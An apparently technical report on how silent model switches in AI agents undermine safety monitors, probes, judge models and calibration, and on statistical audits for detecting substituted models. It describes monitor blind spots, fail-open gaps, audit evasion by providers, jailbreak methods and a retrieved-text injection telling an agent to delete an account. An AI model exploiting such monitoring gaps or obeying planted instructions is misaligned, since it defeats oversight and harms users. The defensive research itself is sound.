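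A switch could cause any of these problems even if the fallback model isn't trying to hide anything. The operator may have access to the primary model's full reasoning but only a summary, or nothing, from the fallback model. A monitor that searches for suspicious passages may then return a low suspicion score because it has no text to search. The harness should treat missing reasoning as a failed check, because an empty record is not evidence that the action was safe.

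Shorter reasoning does not necessarily make a model harder to monitor. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) ran the same monitoring tests on two related models, Gemma and DiffusionGemma. DiffusionGemma wrote shorter reasoning on every test but was about as easy to monitor, although the researchers suspect that it sometimes reasons in ways that its text does not reveal. An alarm threshold could still need adjusting if the monitor's score depends on the length of the reasoning, for instance because it counts suspicious phrases.

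How much a model's reasoning reveals also depends on its training. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) describes models whose reasoning became less informative after training that compressed it or penalized what a monitor flagged. It reports that further training restored most of the lost information. The same monitor may therefore work much better on one model than on another with similar abilities.

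### Probes of internal activity

Probes are the monitors most closely tied to one model. A probe learns which patterns in a model's internal activations go with, say, a harmful request. A different model may have a different number of layers and will arrange the same information differently, so the old probe's output would be meaningless even if the harness could run it. Commercial APIs generally do not expose activations, so an operator who fails over from an open-weight model to a commercial one would lose the probe completely.

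Even a modest update to the same model can spoil a probe. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained probes on Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B for four tasks, such as detecting harmful requests or personal information. Duan then froze the probes, updated the models in up to 12 ways and measured the probes again, making 2,520 comparisons. Quantization, which stores a model's weights less precisely to save memory, lowered the AUROC by at least 0.05 in only 1% to 3% of cases, depending on the method. Fine-tuning did so in 43% to 54% of cases, and left about one probe in seven with an AUROC below 0.70.

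The damage varied between tasks. Probes for personal information had a large drop in 57% of cases, compared with 8% for probes that distinguish unsafe requests from safe ones that resemble them. Small changes in AUROC could also hide larger losses at the strict alarm thresholds an operator would use. For probes that detect high-stakes situations, the median AUROC fell by 0.014, but the share of cases caught at a 1% false-alarm rate fell by about 12 percentage points.

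These losses were usually repairable. Duan ran the same unlabeled prompts through the old and new versions of a model, then fitted a mathematical map from the new version's internal activity back to the old version's. With it, the original probes recovered in all 111 cases that needed repair. Recovery was measured by AUROC, which doesn't depend on a threshold, so an operator would still need to check the alarm threshold afterwards. The updates in Duan's study also kept the same architecture, with matching layers, so it is safest to assume that a fallback from another model family needs a new probe.

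A new probe for the fallback model may also miss different attacks, so building it by the same method does not guarantee the same protection. Tehabsim and colleagues used one method to build a jailbreak detector for each of their chat models and set each threshold on real prompts. The detectors caught 96% of one family of attacks on Llama-3 and 11% on Mistral.

### When the monitor itself fails

Many monitors are language models too, so they can also have outages, hit rate limits or have their versions retired. If the monitor does not answer, the harness can fail open, letting the agent continue unchecked, or fail closed, making the action wait or stop. For agents that can take sensitive cybersecurity actions, OpenAI tells developers in its API guidance to review each proposed tool call before it runs and to "fail closed when review is unavailable".

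The risk of failing open depends on when the monitor fails. Suppose the monitor is unavailable for 1% of all steps. If its outages are independent of the primary model's, about 1% of the fallback model's steps go unchecked. But if the same outage takes down both the monitor and the primary model, most of the fallback model's steps go unchecked, even though the monitor still checks 99% of all steps.

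Failing closed also has drawbacks. It can stop the agent during the outage that failover was supposed to get it through, and it lets anyone who can make the monitor time out stall the agent. A sensible compromise for the shop would be to let the agent keep reading messages and drafting replies, but hold refunds and outgoing email until the monitor works again, since a delayed refund is easier to put right than a wrong one.

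*Recursive Governance* (2026) proposes suspending the agent whenever its model changes, even if the monitor is running normally. The monitor compares the agent's reasoning with a baseline from earlier approved runs, and that baseline is meaningless for a new model version. The proposal therefore discards the baseline and allows the agent to return only after it passes a new validation. This is reasonable for a planned upgrade, but if an outage forces the switch mid-task, the operator effectively has no failover unless they have already validated the fallback model and stored a separate baseline for it.

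The monitor's own model can also change while the check appears to run as usual. *RAILS* (2026) asked nine language models to decide whether to approve an agent's work in the same 48 scenarios. Individual models approved between 0% and 96.7% of the defective reports. Four models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, never approved a defective report but approved only 42% to 50% of the legitimate work. Every model that approved more than 70% of the legitimate work also approved at least 43% of the defective reports. Changing the monitor's model could therefore leave the agent nearly unmonitored or block about half of its legitimate work.

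A replacement judge may also give answers that the harness can't read. *aipsy-judge* (2026) tested seven open-weight models as judges of whether chatbot replies were psychologically safe, using the same prompt and verdict-reading software for each. Three often failed to give a verdict in the required format, and the worst, Llama-3.1-8B, gave a readable verdict for only 22% of items. Three others followed the format but caught almost none of the unsafe replies. The harness needs a rule for unreadable verdicts as well as for missing ones. At that rate, with Llama-3.1-8B as the backup judge, a harness that allowed actions with unreadable verdicts would leave 78% of actions unchecked, and one that blocked them would stop 78%.

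The second kind of failure is harder to notice because a judge that approves everything in the correct format appears to be working on a dashboard. An operator could catch it by regularly sending the judge a few examples it should flag.

### Recalibrating for each model

The clearest test of an old threshold on a new model comes from question answering. In *Certified Adaptive Refresh*, Dubey and Huo (2026) studied a system that returns a set of possible answers, where a miss means the set lacks the correct one. They replaced the system's model with a weaker one and aimed for a miss rate of at most 10%. The miss rate was 16.4% with a threshold based on the old model's scores, and averaged 9.9% with one based on the new model's scores for 100 fresh questions. The experiment did not involve a safety monitor, but a monitor's alarm threshold works in much the same way.

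Fresh data from the new model corrected the average miss rate, but with only 100 examples, the miss rate at any one threshold can differ widely from that average. Dubey and Huo calculate that an operator who wanted 98.75% confidence in a particular threshold could promise only that its miss rate was below 17.5%.

Gao gives the minimum number of harmless cases needed to set any threshold with 95% confidence that its false-alarm rate is at most α:

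*m* ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − α)

Setting an alarm threshold takes at least 29 independent harmless cases for a 10% false alarm rate, 59 for 5% and 299 for 1%. Thirty steps of one refund count as one case, as do ten attempts at the same task. On a second benchmark, Gao had only 23 independent harmless cases, too few even for a 10% rate, so the procedure did not set a threshold.

It is also better to collect more than the minimum of 299 harmless cases, because more cases would allow a lower threshold with the same confidence. With only 299, the threshold has to be the highest score among them, which would average about 2.9 in the shop's example. The monitor would then catch about 55% of the primary model's harmful tasks instead of 75%.

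Because a fallback model's behavior can depend on the history it inherits, its calibration cases should start with the primary model's work and switch to the fallback partway through. For switches caused by a safety filter, they should also include harmless tasks that trigger the filter. A smaller correction may be enough in some systems. *Route, Communicate, and Reason* (2026) describes a group of cooperating models that use learned thresholds to control the messages between them. After one model was replaced, 64 queries were enough to rescale the new model's messages to fit the old thresholds. Without this correction, accuracy immediately fell by 18 points. That result concerns accuracy, but a monitor with a strict limit on false alarms would probably need more data.

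Calibrating more models also makes it more likely that at least one threshold is wrong. If each threshold has a 5% chance of missing its target, and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one of 28 misses is 76%. Dubey and Huo divide a single 5% error allowance among all the calibrations. With an equal split and a 1% false-alarm target, this raises the minimum number of harmless cases needed to calibrate each model from 299 to 630.

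Recalibrating on harmless cases can restore the false-alarm rate, but it doesn't measure how many harmful tasks the monitor catches. In the shop's example, recalibration moves the fallback model's threshold to 2.83, and the monitor then misses 80% of harmful tasks. The shop would need examples of the fallback model misbehaving to discover this. If detection were this poor, the shop would need to improve the monitor or give the fallback model fewer permissions, because no threshold can separate scores that overlap so much.

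An operator could use the stricter threshold, 2.83, for both models. This would keep false alarms at or below 1% for either model, but the monitor would catch only 57% of the primary model's harmful tasks. Separate thresholds avoid that loss, but they require identifying which model produced each step, so the monitor would apply the wrong threshold after a silent substitution.

Statistical tests can sometimes detect that a monitor's calibration has changed even if nobody has reported a switch. Farran (2026), in *When Your Model Stops Working*, describes a test that can run indefinitely while keeping the total chance of a false alarm below a chosen limit. The test has to compare predictions with true outcomes, and an operator may not learn for weeks whether a refund was wrong. Farran tried it on synthetic data streams with thousands of observations before and after each change. Such a test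 might reveal that a provider had permanently replaced a model, but it would be far too slow to catch a switch that lasts 19 steps.

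## Finding out which model answered

To apply the right alarm threshold or check whether an old safety test still covers the agent, an operator has to know which model wrote each step. If the provider doesn't disclose a switch, the operator can look for clues in the data returned with each answer or run statistical tests on the answers.

### The model name in the response

API responses usually include the name of the model that answered. A user discovered the Codex switch to GPT-5.2 by finding that name in a log. But the provider's software fills in the name, so the operator has to trust the provider to report it accurately. A reseller running a cheaper model could copy the requested name into every response. Even an accurate name can leave a change undetected, as it would have with Anthropic's hidden limits on Fable 5.

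*Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways* (Lin, Wan and colleagues, 2026) uses two other fields to look for switches within a conversation. The system fingerprint is a code that typically changes when the underlying model does. The cached-token count is the number of prompt tokens the server has already processed and can reuse. It drops after a switch because the new model has to process the history from the beginning.

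Lin and colleagues held the same 25-turn conversation five times through each of ten commercial gateways. For GPT-4o, OpenAI's API returned a single fingerprint and reused 48.7% of the prompt, while one gateway returned four fingerprints and reused 4.2%. At the last turn, the model behind that gateway recalled an early fact and its later update in only two of five conversations, compared with all five on OpenAI's API. The gateway might have switched models, but it could also have been cutting the conversation history to save money.

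*Contagious Fingerprints* (Tian, 2026) points out that a dishonest reseller can forge these fields too. Asking the model for its name is also unreliable. Tian found that DeepSeek called itself ChatGPT in 64% of new conversations, and that a suitable system prompt made every substitute claim to be the model the customer had paid for.

### How a statistical audit works

An auditor who doesn't trust the metadata can compare the endpoint (the address at which a provider serves a model) with a copy known to be genuine. The auditor can run that copy on their own computer if the model is open-weight, or reach it through the developer's official API if the model is closed and sold through a reseller.

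*AgentProv* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) identifies models by their choice of tools. Each test prompt offers several tools that would do the same job, such as three ways to create a calendar entry. Training gives models stable preferences among such tools. The auditor sends each prompt many times to both the endpoint and the genuine copy and counts the choices.

The next step is to choose a test statistic, a number that measures how far apart the two sets of answers are. Suppose the genuine model picks tools A, B and C in 60%, 30% and 10% of 50 tries, and the endpoint picks them in 40%, 40% and 20%. The statistic is the sum of the squared differences:

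*T* = (0.6 − 0.4)² + (0.3 − 0.4)² + (0.1 − 0.2)² = 0.06

To find out whether 0.06 is large, the auditor pools the 100 choices, splits them at random into two groups of 50, recalculates *T*, and repeats this 1,000 times. If the endpoint runs the genuine model, the real split should look like a random one. The auditor flags the endpoint only if its *T* is higher than 95% of the random values, which limits false alarms to about 5%. About 10% of random splits would give 0.06 or more, so this endpoint would pass.

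One prompt is therefore too little evidence. Wang and colleagues ran 20 prompts 50 times each, for a total of 1,000 queries per model. This let them distinguish all 630 pairs of 36 open-weight models, and they never reported a difference when comparing a model with itself. With only five runs of each prompt, they distinguished 66% of the pairs. The full audit costs less than a dollar at typical prices.

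Earlier audits compared text. Gao, Liang and Guestrin introduced model equality testing, which measures how often two sets of answers match position by position and uses the same shuffling procedure. According to Wang and colleagues, it flagged 11 of 31 commercial endpoints for Meta's Llama models. A flag means the endpoint's answers differ from the reference, but a different model is not always the cause. When Wang and colleagues added system prompts to five small models without changing their weights, model equality testing wrongly flagged 10 of 15 cases, and AgentProv wrongly flagged one.

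### How a provider could evade an audit

*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) examines how a provider could avoid being caught substituting another model for the one it advertises. The provider could serve a quantized copy of the advertised model, which is cheaper to run and behaves almost identically. It could randomly mix answers from the genuine model and a substitute. It could also recognize test questions and send only those to the genuine model, or withhold the data that an auditor needs.

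Most methods failed against at least one of these tactics. Classifiers that can usually tell different models apart by their writing were only about 50% accurate, no better than guessing, at distinguishing a model from its quantized copy. Benchmark scores also barely differed, with Llama-3-70B scoring 78.2% on a broad knowledge test and its quantized copy scoring 77.8%. Model equality testing had some success with quantized copies of larger models, but when the copy supplied only 20% of the answers, the test flagged the endpoint about as often as it would flag one that served only the original model.

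Comparing answers word for word does not show which model answered. Cai and colleagues set two models to always choose the most likely next word, yet in 100 queries the answers from commercial APIs never exactly matched those from their own copies of the models. Differences in hardware and software are probably enough to cause the mismatches.

The strongest software evidence came from log probabilities, which record how much probability the model assigned to each word it wrote. They can reveal quantization, but they also vary somewhat with hardware, and the auditor needs the genuine weights to compute reference values. A provider can also stop returning them. Cai and colleagues concluded that no software method reliably catches a determined provider.

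Audits may not be hard to recognize. Tian trained a simple classifier that identified 98% of test questions of several common kinds and mistook only 1% of real users' requests for tests. A reseller with such a classifier could pass audits that use such questions and still serve the cheaper model to nearly everyone else.

### API-TAIL

In *API-TAIL*, Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026) designed an audit for partial substitution, in which each request goes to a substitute model with probability ρ. The auditor sends ordinary prompts and needs no output beyond the text of the answers, but must have the weights of the advertised model.

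Honest providers may run the same model at different temperatures, which control how random the answers are, and may add a system prompt or a penalty for repeating words. These settings make the whole batch of answers a little more or less typical of the model. A substitute model instead produces individual answers that look very unusual for the expected model, and API-TAIL searches for these in the tail of the distribution.

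The auditor first runs each answer through a copy of the advertised model and adds up its surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token (a word or part of a word). The score for an answer is

*z* = (actual surprisal − expected surprisal) / standard deviation

where the expected value and standard deviation are those for tokens that the model itself would have chosen at the same points. The auditor then picks the one temperature that brings the sum of all the scores closest to zero, which removes most of the shift caused by an honest provider's settings. Finally, the auditor counts the answers with *z* above 3 and flags the endpoint if there are too many.

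To set the limit, Mei and colleagues generated answers from the genuine model under 16 to 19 legitimate configurations. For each configuration, they found the count that 95% of simulated honest audits would not exceed, then used the largest of these counts as the limit. In an audit of 200 answers, the limit was between 5 and 8, depending on the model and answer length.

Mei and colleagues required the audit's false-alarm rate to be at most 10% for every honest endpoint. They tested 26 endpoints that appeared honest from their documentation and a short check, and the highest rate was 6.9%. If the audit's configurations had left out repetition and similar penalties, it would have flagged the endpoint run by Qwen's own developer 27% of the time on short answers.

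The table gives the chance of detecting a substitute model using 200 requests. Short answers had at most 30 tokens, and long ones up to 400.

| Advertised model → substitute | Answers | ρ = 5% | ρ = 10% | ρ = 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B → DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Short | 76% | 100% | 100% |
| | Long | 94% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma-4-31B → Gemma-4-26B | Short | 29% | 89% | 100% |
| | Long | 95% | 100% | 100% |
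| Qwen3.8-27B → Qwen3.6-27B, from another provider | Short | 9% | 33% | 73% |
| | Long | 19% | 69% | 98% |
| Qwen3.8-27B → Qwen3.6-27B, from its developer | Short | 11% | 42% | 78% |
| | Long | 0% | 0% | 7% |

A substitute from another company is easy to catch even at 5%, but the previous version of the same model is much harder to catch, which is a problem for operators because an older version is a natural fallback. Doubling the number of requests to 400 raised detection of the third-party Qwen3.6-27B at 10% from 33% to 62% on short answers, but did not improve detection on long answers from the developer's platform.

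API-TAIL still clearly improved on earlier methods. Under the same rule for setting limits, model equality testing and another established test never detected the main substitutes at 10% on short answers. These figures come from batches that Mei and colleagues mixed themselves. A flag on a live endpoint would need investigation, because the audit also flagged one provider that openly adds its own system prompt. It flagged that provider in 79% of audits with short answers and 99% with long ones.

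### Why rare switches are hard to catch

Suppose a provider sends a random 2% of requests to a substitute, and an auditor sends 50 queries. The chance that the genuine model answers all of them is

0.98^50 ≈ 36%

More than a third of such audits receive no substituted answers, so no test could detect a substitution in them. An auditor must send 149 queries to have a 95% chance of receiving at least one substituted answer.

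The auditor also has to recognize that answer. Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026), in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, give a formula for the number of queries needed when some of the substitute's answers are clearly foreign:

*m* = ln(1/δ) / (ρ*q*)

Here δ is the acceptable chance of missing the substitution and *q* is the share of the substitute's answers that reveal the substitution. For ρ = 2%, *q* = 50% and δ = 5%, the auditor needs 300 queries. But if a single suspicious answer raises a flag, keeping the chance of a false alarm below 5% over those 300 queries requires that no more than about one in 6,000 genuine answers look suspicious.

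API-TAIL avoids this by tolerating a few unusual answers, but it then takes more substituted answers to trigger a flag. If 2% of answers were substituted, an audit of 200 requests would receive four of them on average, while the limit on unusual answers is between 5 and 8. Even if every substituted answer counted as unusual and no genuine one did, the audit would flag the endpoint only 2% to 21% of the time.

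Zhang, Zhang and Qin's own audit, IRIS, asks a model for random digits or coin flips, because each model is biased in its own way. For pairs of models that are easy to tell apart, it needed about 64 queries at a substitution rate ρ of 5% and 8 at 40%, a pattern that would give about 160 at 2%. But the version they recommend for practical use, which guards better against false alarms, needs queries roughly in proportion to 1/ρ². It caught 30% substitution 85% of the time with 80 queries, and on that scaling it would need about 18,000 at 2%.

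These calculations assume that switches are random, which is often false. A single 29-minute outage could switch 2% of a day's requests to another model, but an auditor who sent 50 queries in quick succession would probably miss it. Switches caused by a safety filter are even harder to find. A request for random digits is unlikely to trigger the filter, so IRIS could pass an endpoint that sends every risky request to a different model.

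### What audits of resellers found

*Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) audited resellers that offer unofficial access to models such as GPT-5 and Gemini. The researchers found 17 such services in the code behind 187 research papers and closely tested three of them, covering 24 endpoints. Eleven of the endpoints failed a check that identifies a model from its answers to a set of questions. For example, two endpoints sold as GPT-5 gave answers resembling those of GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model. In a controlled trial with known models, the check was right 96% of the time.

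Lin and colleagues found similar variation among gateways. Their classifier recognized 97% of answers from OpenAI's own GPT-5 endpoint. At nine gateways offering GPT-5, the share ranged from 13% to 97%.

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues also measured safety, which most audits do not. They sent harmful requests disguised by four jailbreak methods and had another model score how harmful each answer was. With an attack that reverses the characters in a request, Gemini-2.5-flash's answers scored 0.90 on the official API but only about 0.67 at the resellers. With an attack that encodes the request, GPT-5-mini's answers scored 0.01 on the official API and 0.05 at one reseller. Resellers' answers were therefore sometimes less harmful than the official API's and sometimes more, though the increase for GPT-5-mini was small.

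The lower Gemini scores may not mean that the model was better at refusing harmful requests. All three resellers' endpoints passed the identity check for Gemini-2.5-flash, but they answered about 37% of medical exam questions correctly, compared with 84% for the official API. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues suspect that the resellers were running the real model with its reasoning reduced or turned off. A model that reasons less might also fail to decode a scrambled request, which would make its answers less harmful.

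An operator could therefore confirm that a reseller serves the right model and still have an agent that behaves differently from the one it tested. These tests covered answers to single requests, so they don't measure how an agent's restraint in using tools would change.

### Detecting a switch partway through a conversation

Tian studied a reseller that uses the advertised model for the first four turns of a conversation and a cheaper one for the rest. This could be profitable because each call re-sends the conversation so far, so later turns use more input tokens. In Tian's eight-turn conversations, the last four turns accounted for 79% of the input tokens.

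Such a switch is hard to detect from the text. When DeepSeek wrote an entire conversation, a classifier recognized in 97% of cases that the answers were not from Claude Sonnet 5.5. When DeepSeek took over from Sonnet, the rate fell to 72%. With Claude Haiku 5.5 as the substitute, it fell from 87% to 54%. The substitutes had picked up Sonnet's writing style from the conversation history, much as models picked up their predecessors' working habits in the switching experiments.

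Audits that compare a long conversation with a new one can instead report a switch that never happened, because a model's answers change as its history grows. Using questions about random numbers, Tian flagged the genuine Sonnet as a different model in 28% of long conversations and the genuine Gemma-3-27B in all of them.

In Tian's remedy, LINEUP, the auditor sends the conversation so far to the official API several times at each audited turn, then ranks the suspect answer among the official ones by how typical it looks of the advertised model. If the endpoint is serving the advertised model, the suspect answer is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking. With four official answers per turn and four audited turns, LINEUP detected 81% of substitutions and wrongly flagged 5.6% of conversations without one. The 16 extra calls cost about $0.45 for Sonnet.

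In the refund task, an operator could apply this method to several steps after step 12, as long as the harness did not run the tool calls in the official answers. But if the fallback model answered only step 12, that step would provide too little evidence. With *m* official answers and a false-alarm rate of α, a test of one turn can detect at most (*m* + 1)α of substitutions, which is 25% for four answers and a 5% rate. Tian tested the method on chat and only briefly on models with tool definitions, and the tools never ran.

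The official answers also have to come from about the same time as the suspect one. When Tian collected them two to four days later, LINEUP wrongly flagged 3 of 24 honest conversations with Sonnet. An operator who becomes suspicious a week after a refund went wrong therefore can't rely on this test. If an outage at the developer caused the switch, the official model might not be available for comparison while the fallback was in use.

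Statistical audits work best for detecting a provider that persistently substitutes models. An operator who wants to know which model made a particular payment at step 12 needs a record created at the time, and must trust the provider to have recorded the model honestly.

### Closed models and hardware attestation

An outside auditor cannot run a closed model's weights, which rules out API-TAIL and direct checks of log probabilities. The auditor can use the official API as the reference for testing a reseller, but has no independent copy for testing the developer. If the developer changed the model behind its own API, the reference would change too.

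The auditor could save answers from the official API and compare them with later ones. If they differed, the auditor would know that something had changed, but not whether it was the weights, a hidden system prompt or the amount of reasoning. The auditor also couldn't tell from public information whether a particular customer's requests went to a different model.

Hardware attestation could provide stronger evidence. The provider runs the model in a trusted execution environment, a part of the processor that protects the program and its data from outside interference. The hardware can certify which code and weights are running, and the customer can check the certificate. The customer still has to trust the chip's manufacturer, but relies much less on the provider's word.

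Cai and colleagues tested this with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on one Nvidia H100 chip. With 64 requests running at once, protection reduced total output by 2.9% and increased the wait for the first token by 16%. The slowdown might be different for a much larger model spread across many chips. The bigger obstacle is that providers have to set up the hardware and offer the certificates.

Attestation could in principle work for closed models too. A developer could keep the weights private and publish only a hash, a short code calculated from the weights that changes if they change. If the provider tied a certificate to every call, the operator could check whether the same weights had answered steps 11 and 12, and so detect a single silent switch when it happened.

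## Testing and limiting an agent that may switch models

An operator can test an agent's model switches before deployment and limit what the agent does after a switch in live use. A full test has six steps:

1. List every model that can answer a call, including the monitor's.
2. Test each model alone.
3. Replay stored histories through each fallback model.
4. Force failures in the running system.
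5. Recalibrate the monitor and test it on each model.
6. Compare runs in pairs, allowing for ordinary variation between runs.

The methods come from separate studies, most of them about performance rather than safety, so combining them is partly a matter of judgment.

### Listing the models and screening each one

Suppose the shop's refund agent has a primary model A, a fallback B for outages, and a fallback C for requests that a safety filter blocks. Its monitor runs on a fourth model and has a backup. The shop's list of models should include all of these, plus any model that runs subagents or writes summaries at a handoff. For each one, the shop records the exact version, what triggers a switch to it, and how much of the history it receives.

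Some of this information is in providers' documentation. Anthropic publishes each model's permitted fallbacks through its API. For example, Opus 5 can fall back only to Opus 4.8, and Sonnet 5.5 only to Sonnet 5. By default, a request stays declined if Anthropic recommends no fallback for its category, so the list should also record where the agent stops instead of switching. OpenAI warns that the model behind one of its cybersecurity aliases can change and depends on the customer's approved access, so two projects with identical settings could run different models.

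The next step is to test each model alone, mainly as a quick way to reject bad candidates. The model gets the agent's real system prompt and tools, and the shop scores its tool calls over several turns. Each harmful case needs a harmless one that resembles it, so that the test also measures over-refusal. For example, a customer who wants a refund for an item they never bought could be paired with one who bought the item but lost the receipt.

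Tool use needs its own tests because training that makes a model safer in conversation can make it less safe with tools. *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* (2026) describes a model that developers had trained to resist attacks. When retrieved text contained an instruction to delete a user's account as part of "QA testing", the model complied in 78% of such attacks. The same model without the extra training refused.

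This screen can be fairly small. If a model has no unsafe runs in 59 independent tests, the 95% upper bound on its unsafe rate is 5%. A model with a true rate of 8% would pass less than 1% of the time.

### Replaying stored histories

The easiest way to predict the effect of a switch uses only old logs. The shop would take A's record up to step 11 and assume that B would do as well from there as it did when handling the same complaint alone. Gonuguntla (2026) tested this shortcut on coding agents in *The Replay Gap*, and it failed badly.

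Gonuguntla let one model work on a software problem, then recreated the files as they stood 30% or 70% of the way through its run by repeating the recorded commands in a fresh environment. Another model received the history up to that point and continued the task. As a control, the original model also continued from the same point.

After an early switch, the new model's first command differed from the recorded one in 74% to 77% of runs, compared with 6% to 35% of controls. The recorded run matched the new model's actions for an average of only 3% to 8% of the remaining steps. The log-based shortcut predicted failure for all three switched runs that solved their problem and success for two that did not. These five cases are weak evidence about outcomes, because the two small models solved at most 3% of the problems alone. The evidence that the runs diverged is much stronger, since it comes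 from about 700 continued runs.

The shop should therefore let the fallback model act in a copy of the shop's systems, with an order database that already contains the first refund and a mail server that delivers nothing. Khraishi and colleagues recommend a similar "handoff regression", in which an operator runs past conversations through each candidate model before upgrading or adding a fallback. The fallback model should receive the history exactly as the live harness would pass it, including any summary and omitting any reasoning that the switch would remove. Real histories contain customers' names and addresses, so the shop may need to replace these before sending the histories to another provider.

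Six handoff points cover the main risks in the refund task.

| Handoff point | What the shop checks |
|---|---|
| Early: A has looked up the order but paid nothing | Whether B follows the refund rules from the start |
| Middle: A has refunded one item | Whether B counts the first refund toward the $100 limit |
| Late: A has settled the complaint except for a final email | Whether B finishes the job without repeating earlier work |
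| Just after a refusal: A has declined a refund that the rules forbid | Whether B grants it when the customer asks again |
| Just before an irreversible action: A is about to pay | Whether B checks the amount and the recipient itself |
| After a prompt injection: A has read a planted instruction and ignored it | Whether B obeys it |

Late handoffs need tests because difficult decisions can come near the end of a task. Alfred and Bob (2026), in *The handoff that saved 3%, not 30%*, replayed 20 logged jobs from their own agents to see whether a cheaper model could take over once the planning was done. They counted a step as hard if, for example, it involved finding a new file or needed a long stretch of reasoning. By this definition, 38% of the steps after the planned handoff were hard, and all 20 jobs had a hard step well after it.

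Ordinary logs may contain few refusals or attacks, but the shop can create histories that include them by running A on adversarial tasks in the copy and saving its record at the right moment. It should also keep some histories in which A made a mistake, because a real fallback model would sometimes take over after one.

### How many switched runs to make

If about 300 switched runs produce no unsafe action, the 95% upper bound on the unsafe rate is near 1%. Lowering that bound to 0.1% takes 2,995 such runs. Each kind of switch requires its own set of runs, and only runs in which the switch happened count.

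The shop should decide in advance what to do about a single failure. A fallback model with a true unsafe rate of 0.1% has only a 74% chance of completing 299 runs without a failure, so a rule that allows no failures would reject about one such model in four. Allowing one failure takes 473 runs for the same 1% bound, and allowing two takes 628. Planning 299 runs and extending the test to 473 only if one fails would raise the chance of passing a model with a true rate of 1% from 5% to 7.6%.

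The runs also have to be independent. If the shop cuts 100 stored tasks at three points each, it gets 300 runs, but the three runs from one complaint tend to succeed or fail together. If the correlation between them is 0.5, the 300 runs contain about as much information as 150 independent ones. With no failures, they would support an upper bound of about 2% on the failure rate.

Kaur shows that the value of a clean result also depends on how well the test separates safe models from unsafe ones. Suppose unsafe models fail a test 90% of the time and safe models fail it 10% of the time. One clean run then divides the odds that the model is unsafe by nine. Passing a test that nearly every model passes provides almost no evidence of safety. Operators rarely know these rates, but the principle favors testing mostly handoffs that come just before an irreversible action or after a prompt injection.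 The failure rate on these difficult handoffs will not match the rate in ordinary work, so the operator should report the two separately.

Suppose the refund agent can switch from A to B, from B back to A, and from A to C. Making 299 runs at each of the six handoff points for every switch would take 5,382 runs. Making 299 runs at each of the two points where a mistake matters most, and 59 at each of the other four, would take 2,502. The shop would then have a bound near 1% at those two points and near 5% at the others.

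### Choosing which switches to test

An operator who cannot test every switch can start by excluding from testing those that the software never makes. Three models form six ordered pairs, but the refund agent uses only three of those pairs. The operator can then rank the remaining switches by how many risky decisions each one affects, weighted by the damage a mistake would do.

A rare switch can be more important to test than a common one. Suppose that in 10,000 tasks, outages send 200 to B, and 2% of those involve a risky decision after the switch. The safety filter sends 50 tasks to C, and 80% of those involve a risky decision after the switch. B then handles four risky tasks and C handles 40, so the shop should test the switch to C first, even though it happens a quarter as often.

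For a larger group of models, an operator could run a small test of every pair and use the results to calculate the two numbers per model that Khraishi and colleagues use to predict switch effects. They suggest testing in more depth the pairs that these numbers predict poorly. Measuring unsafe actions directly in these tests would be difficult, because 30 runs at a 1% failure rate will usually contain no failures. The shop could instead measure a more frequent behavior, such as skipping the tracking-number check, but it would have to assume that this behavior is related to harm.

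Allowing fewer switches may be easier. Cutting a router from 28 models to four reduces the number of ordered pairs from 756 to 12.

### Forcing failures in the running system

Replayed histories test a model's decisions, but they can miss faults in the software that performs the switch. To find these, the shop deliberately makes the primary model fail in a complete test system. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) provides a mix of faults to use: 30% timeouts, 25% server errors, 20% rate limits and 15% network failures, with truncated, malformed and empty responses making up the rest. The paper uses this mix to simulate failing tools and services, so the shop would need to apply the same faults to model calls.

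A planned fault does not always happen. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026), faults that made a tool unavailable occurred in only 71% of the runs meant to include them, and faults that changed a tool's parameters occurred in only 74%. Half of all faults occurred by step 3, so the shop would learn little about failures at step 12 from a test with the same timing. The shop should count only runs in which the fault occurred, and choose for itself the steps at which some of the faults occur.

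A switch can also fail because of the history's format. According to Google's *Thought signatures*, Gemini 3 models return an error if the history of tool calls lacks the encrypted reasoning that goes with it. A history written by another company's model will not have this. Google Cloud's *Thought signatures* documents a value that skips the check, but recommends it only as a last resort because it makes the model perform worse. If the original model has an outage, an untested failover to Gemini could therefore fail too.

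Lost reasoning produces no such error. Anthropic preserves the reasoning in a Fable 5.1 conversation only for the model that wrote it or a newer one, so falling back to an older model loses it. Switching from the older model to the newer one may preserve it, so a test in only that direction can miss the problem. The most direct check is to save the complete request that the fallback model receives and compare it with what the primary model would have received.

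The most expensive fault for the shop is a refund that goes through just before the connection fails. The fallback model receives the request to pay but no result, so it might pay again. In *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, Xu (2026) studied such interruptions using a small test system that raised alerts, updated tickets and moved cases between states. Each trial reused a recorded model response, so the results describe the software around the model and do not depend on which model runs next.

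When a response was lost or delayed, three simple designs repeated the action in 66 of 100 trials, and a fuller design never did. The simple designs repeated every alert and ticket update. They never repeated a change of case state, because the target system first checked whether the case was still in the expected state. A refund tool can do the same by checking that nobody has already refunded the item.

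The fuller design used an idempotency key, a code that lets the receiving system recognize a repeated request and ignore it. This prevents a second payment, but the agent still can't tell from the key whether the first one went through. When Xu kept the keys but removed the step that checks the target system after a crash, no action happened twice, but the outcome remained unknown in all 100 trials. The harness should therefore record each refund before sending the request and, after any failure, check the payment system to see whether the refund went through.

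Xu's keys depended partly on the content of the request, and Xu tested only retries with identical content. After a model switch, the fallback model might give a different reason for the refund or calculate a different amount, and the payment system could then treat the request as new. A key based on the complaint and the damaged item would avoid this.

### Testing the monitor

The shop can reuse the runs from the replay tests to recalibrate the monitor for each kind of switch and measure how much the monitor catches, so the shop needs few extra runs.

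Good fallback models may produce too few harmful runs to measure the monitor's detection rate. The shop can instruct them to misbehave in the test copy, although deliberate misbehavior may be easier to spot than a mistake. If the monitor catches 48 of 60 such runs, the detection rate is 80%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 68% to 88%. A sample of this size can show that a monitor has largely stopped working, but it is too small to detect a five-point drop in the detection rate.

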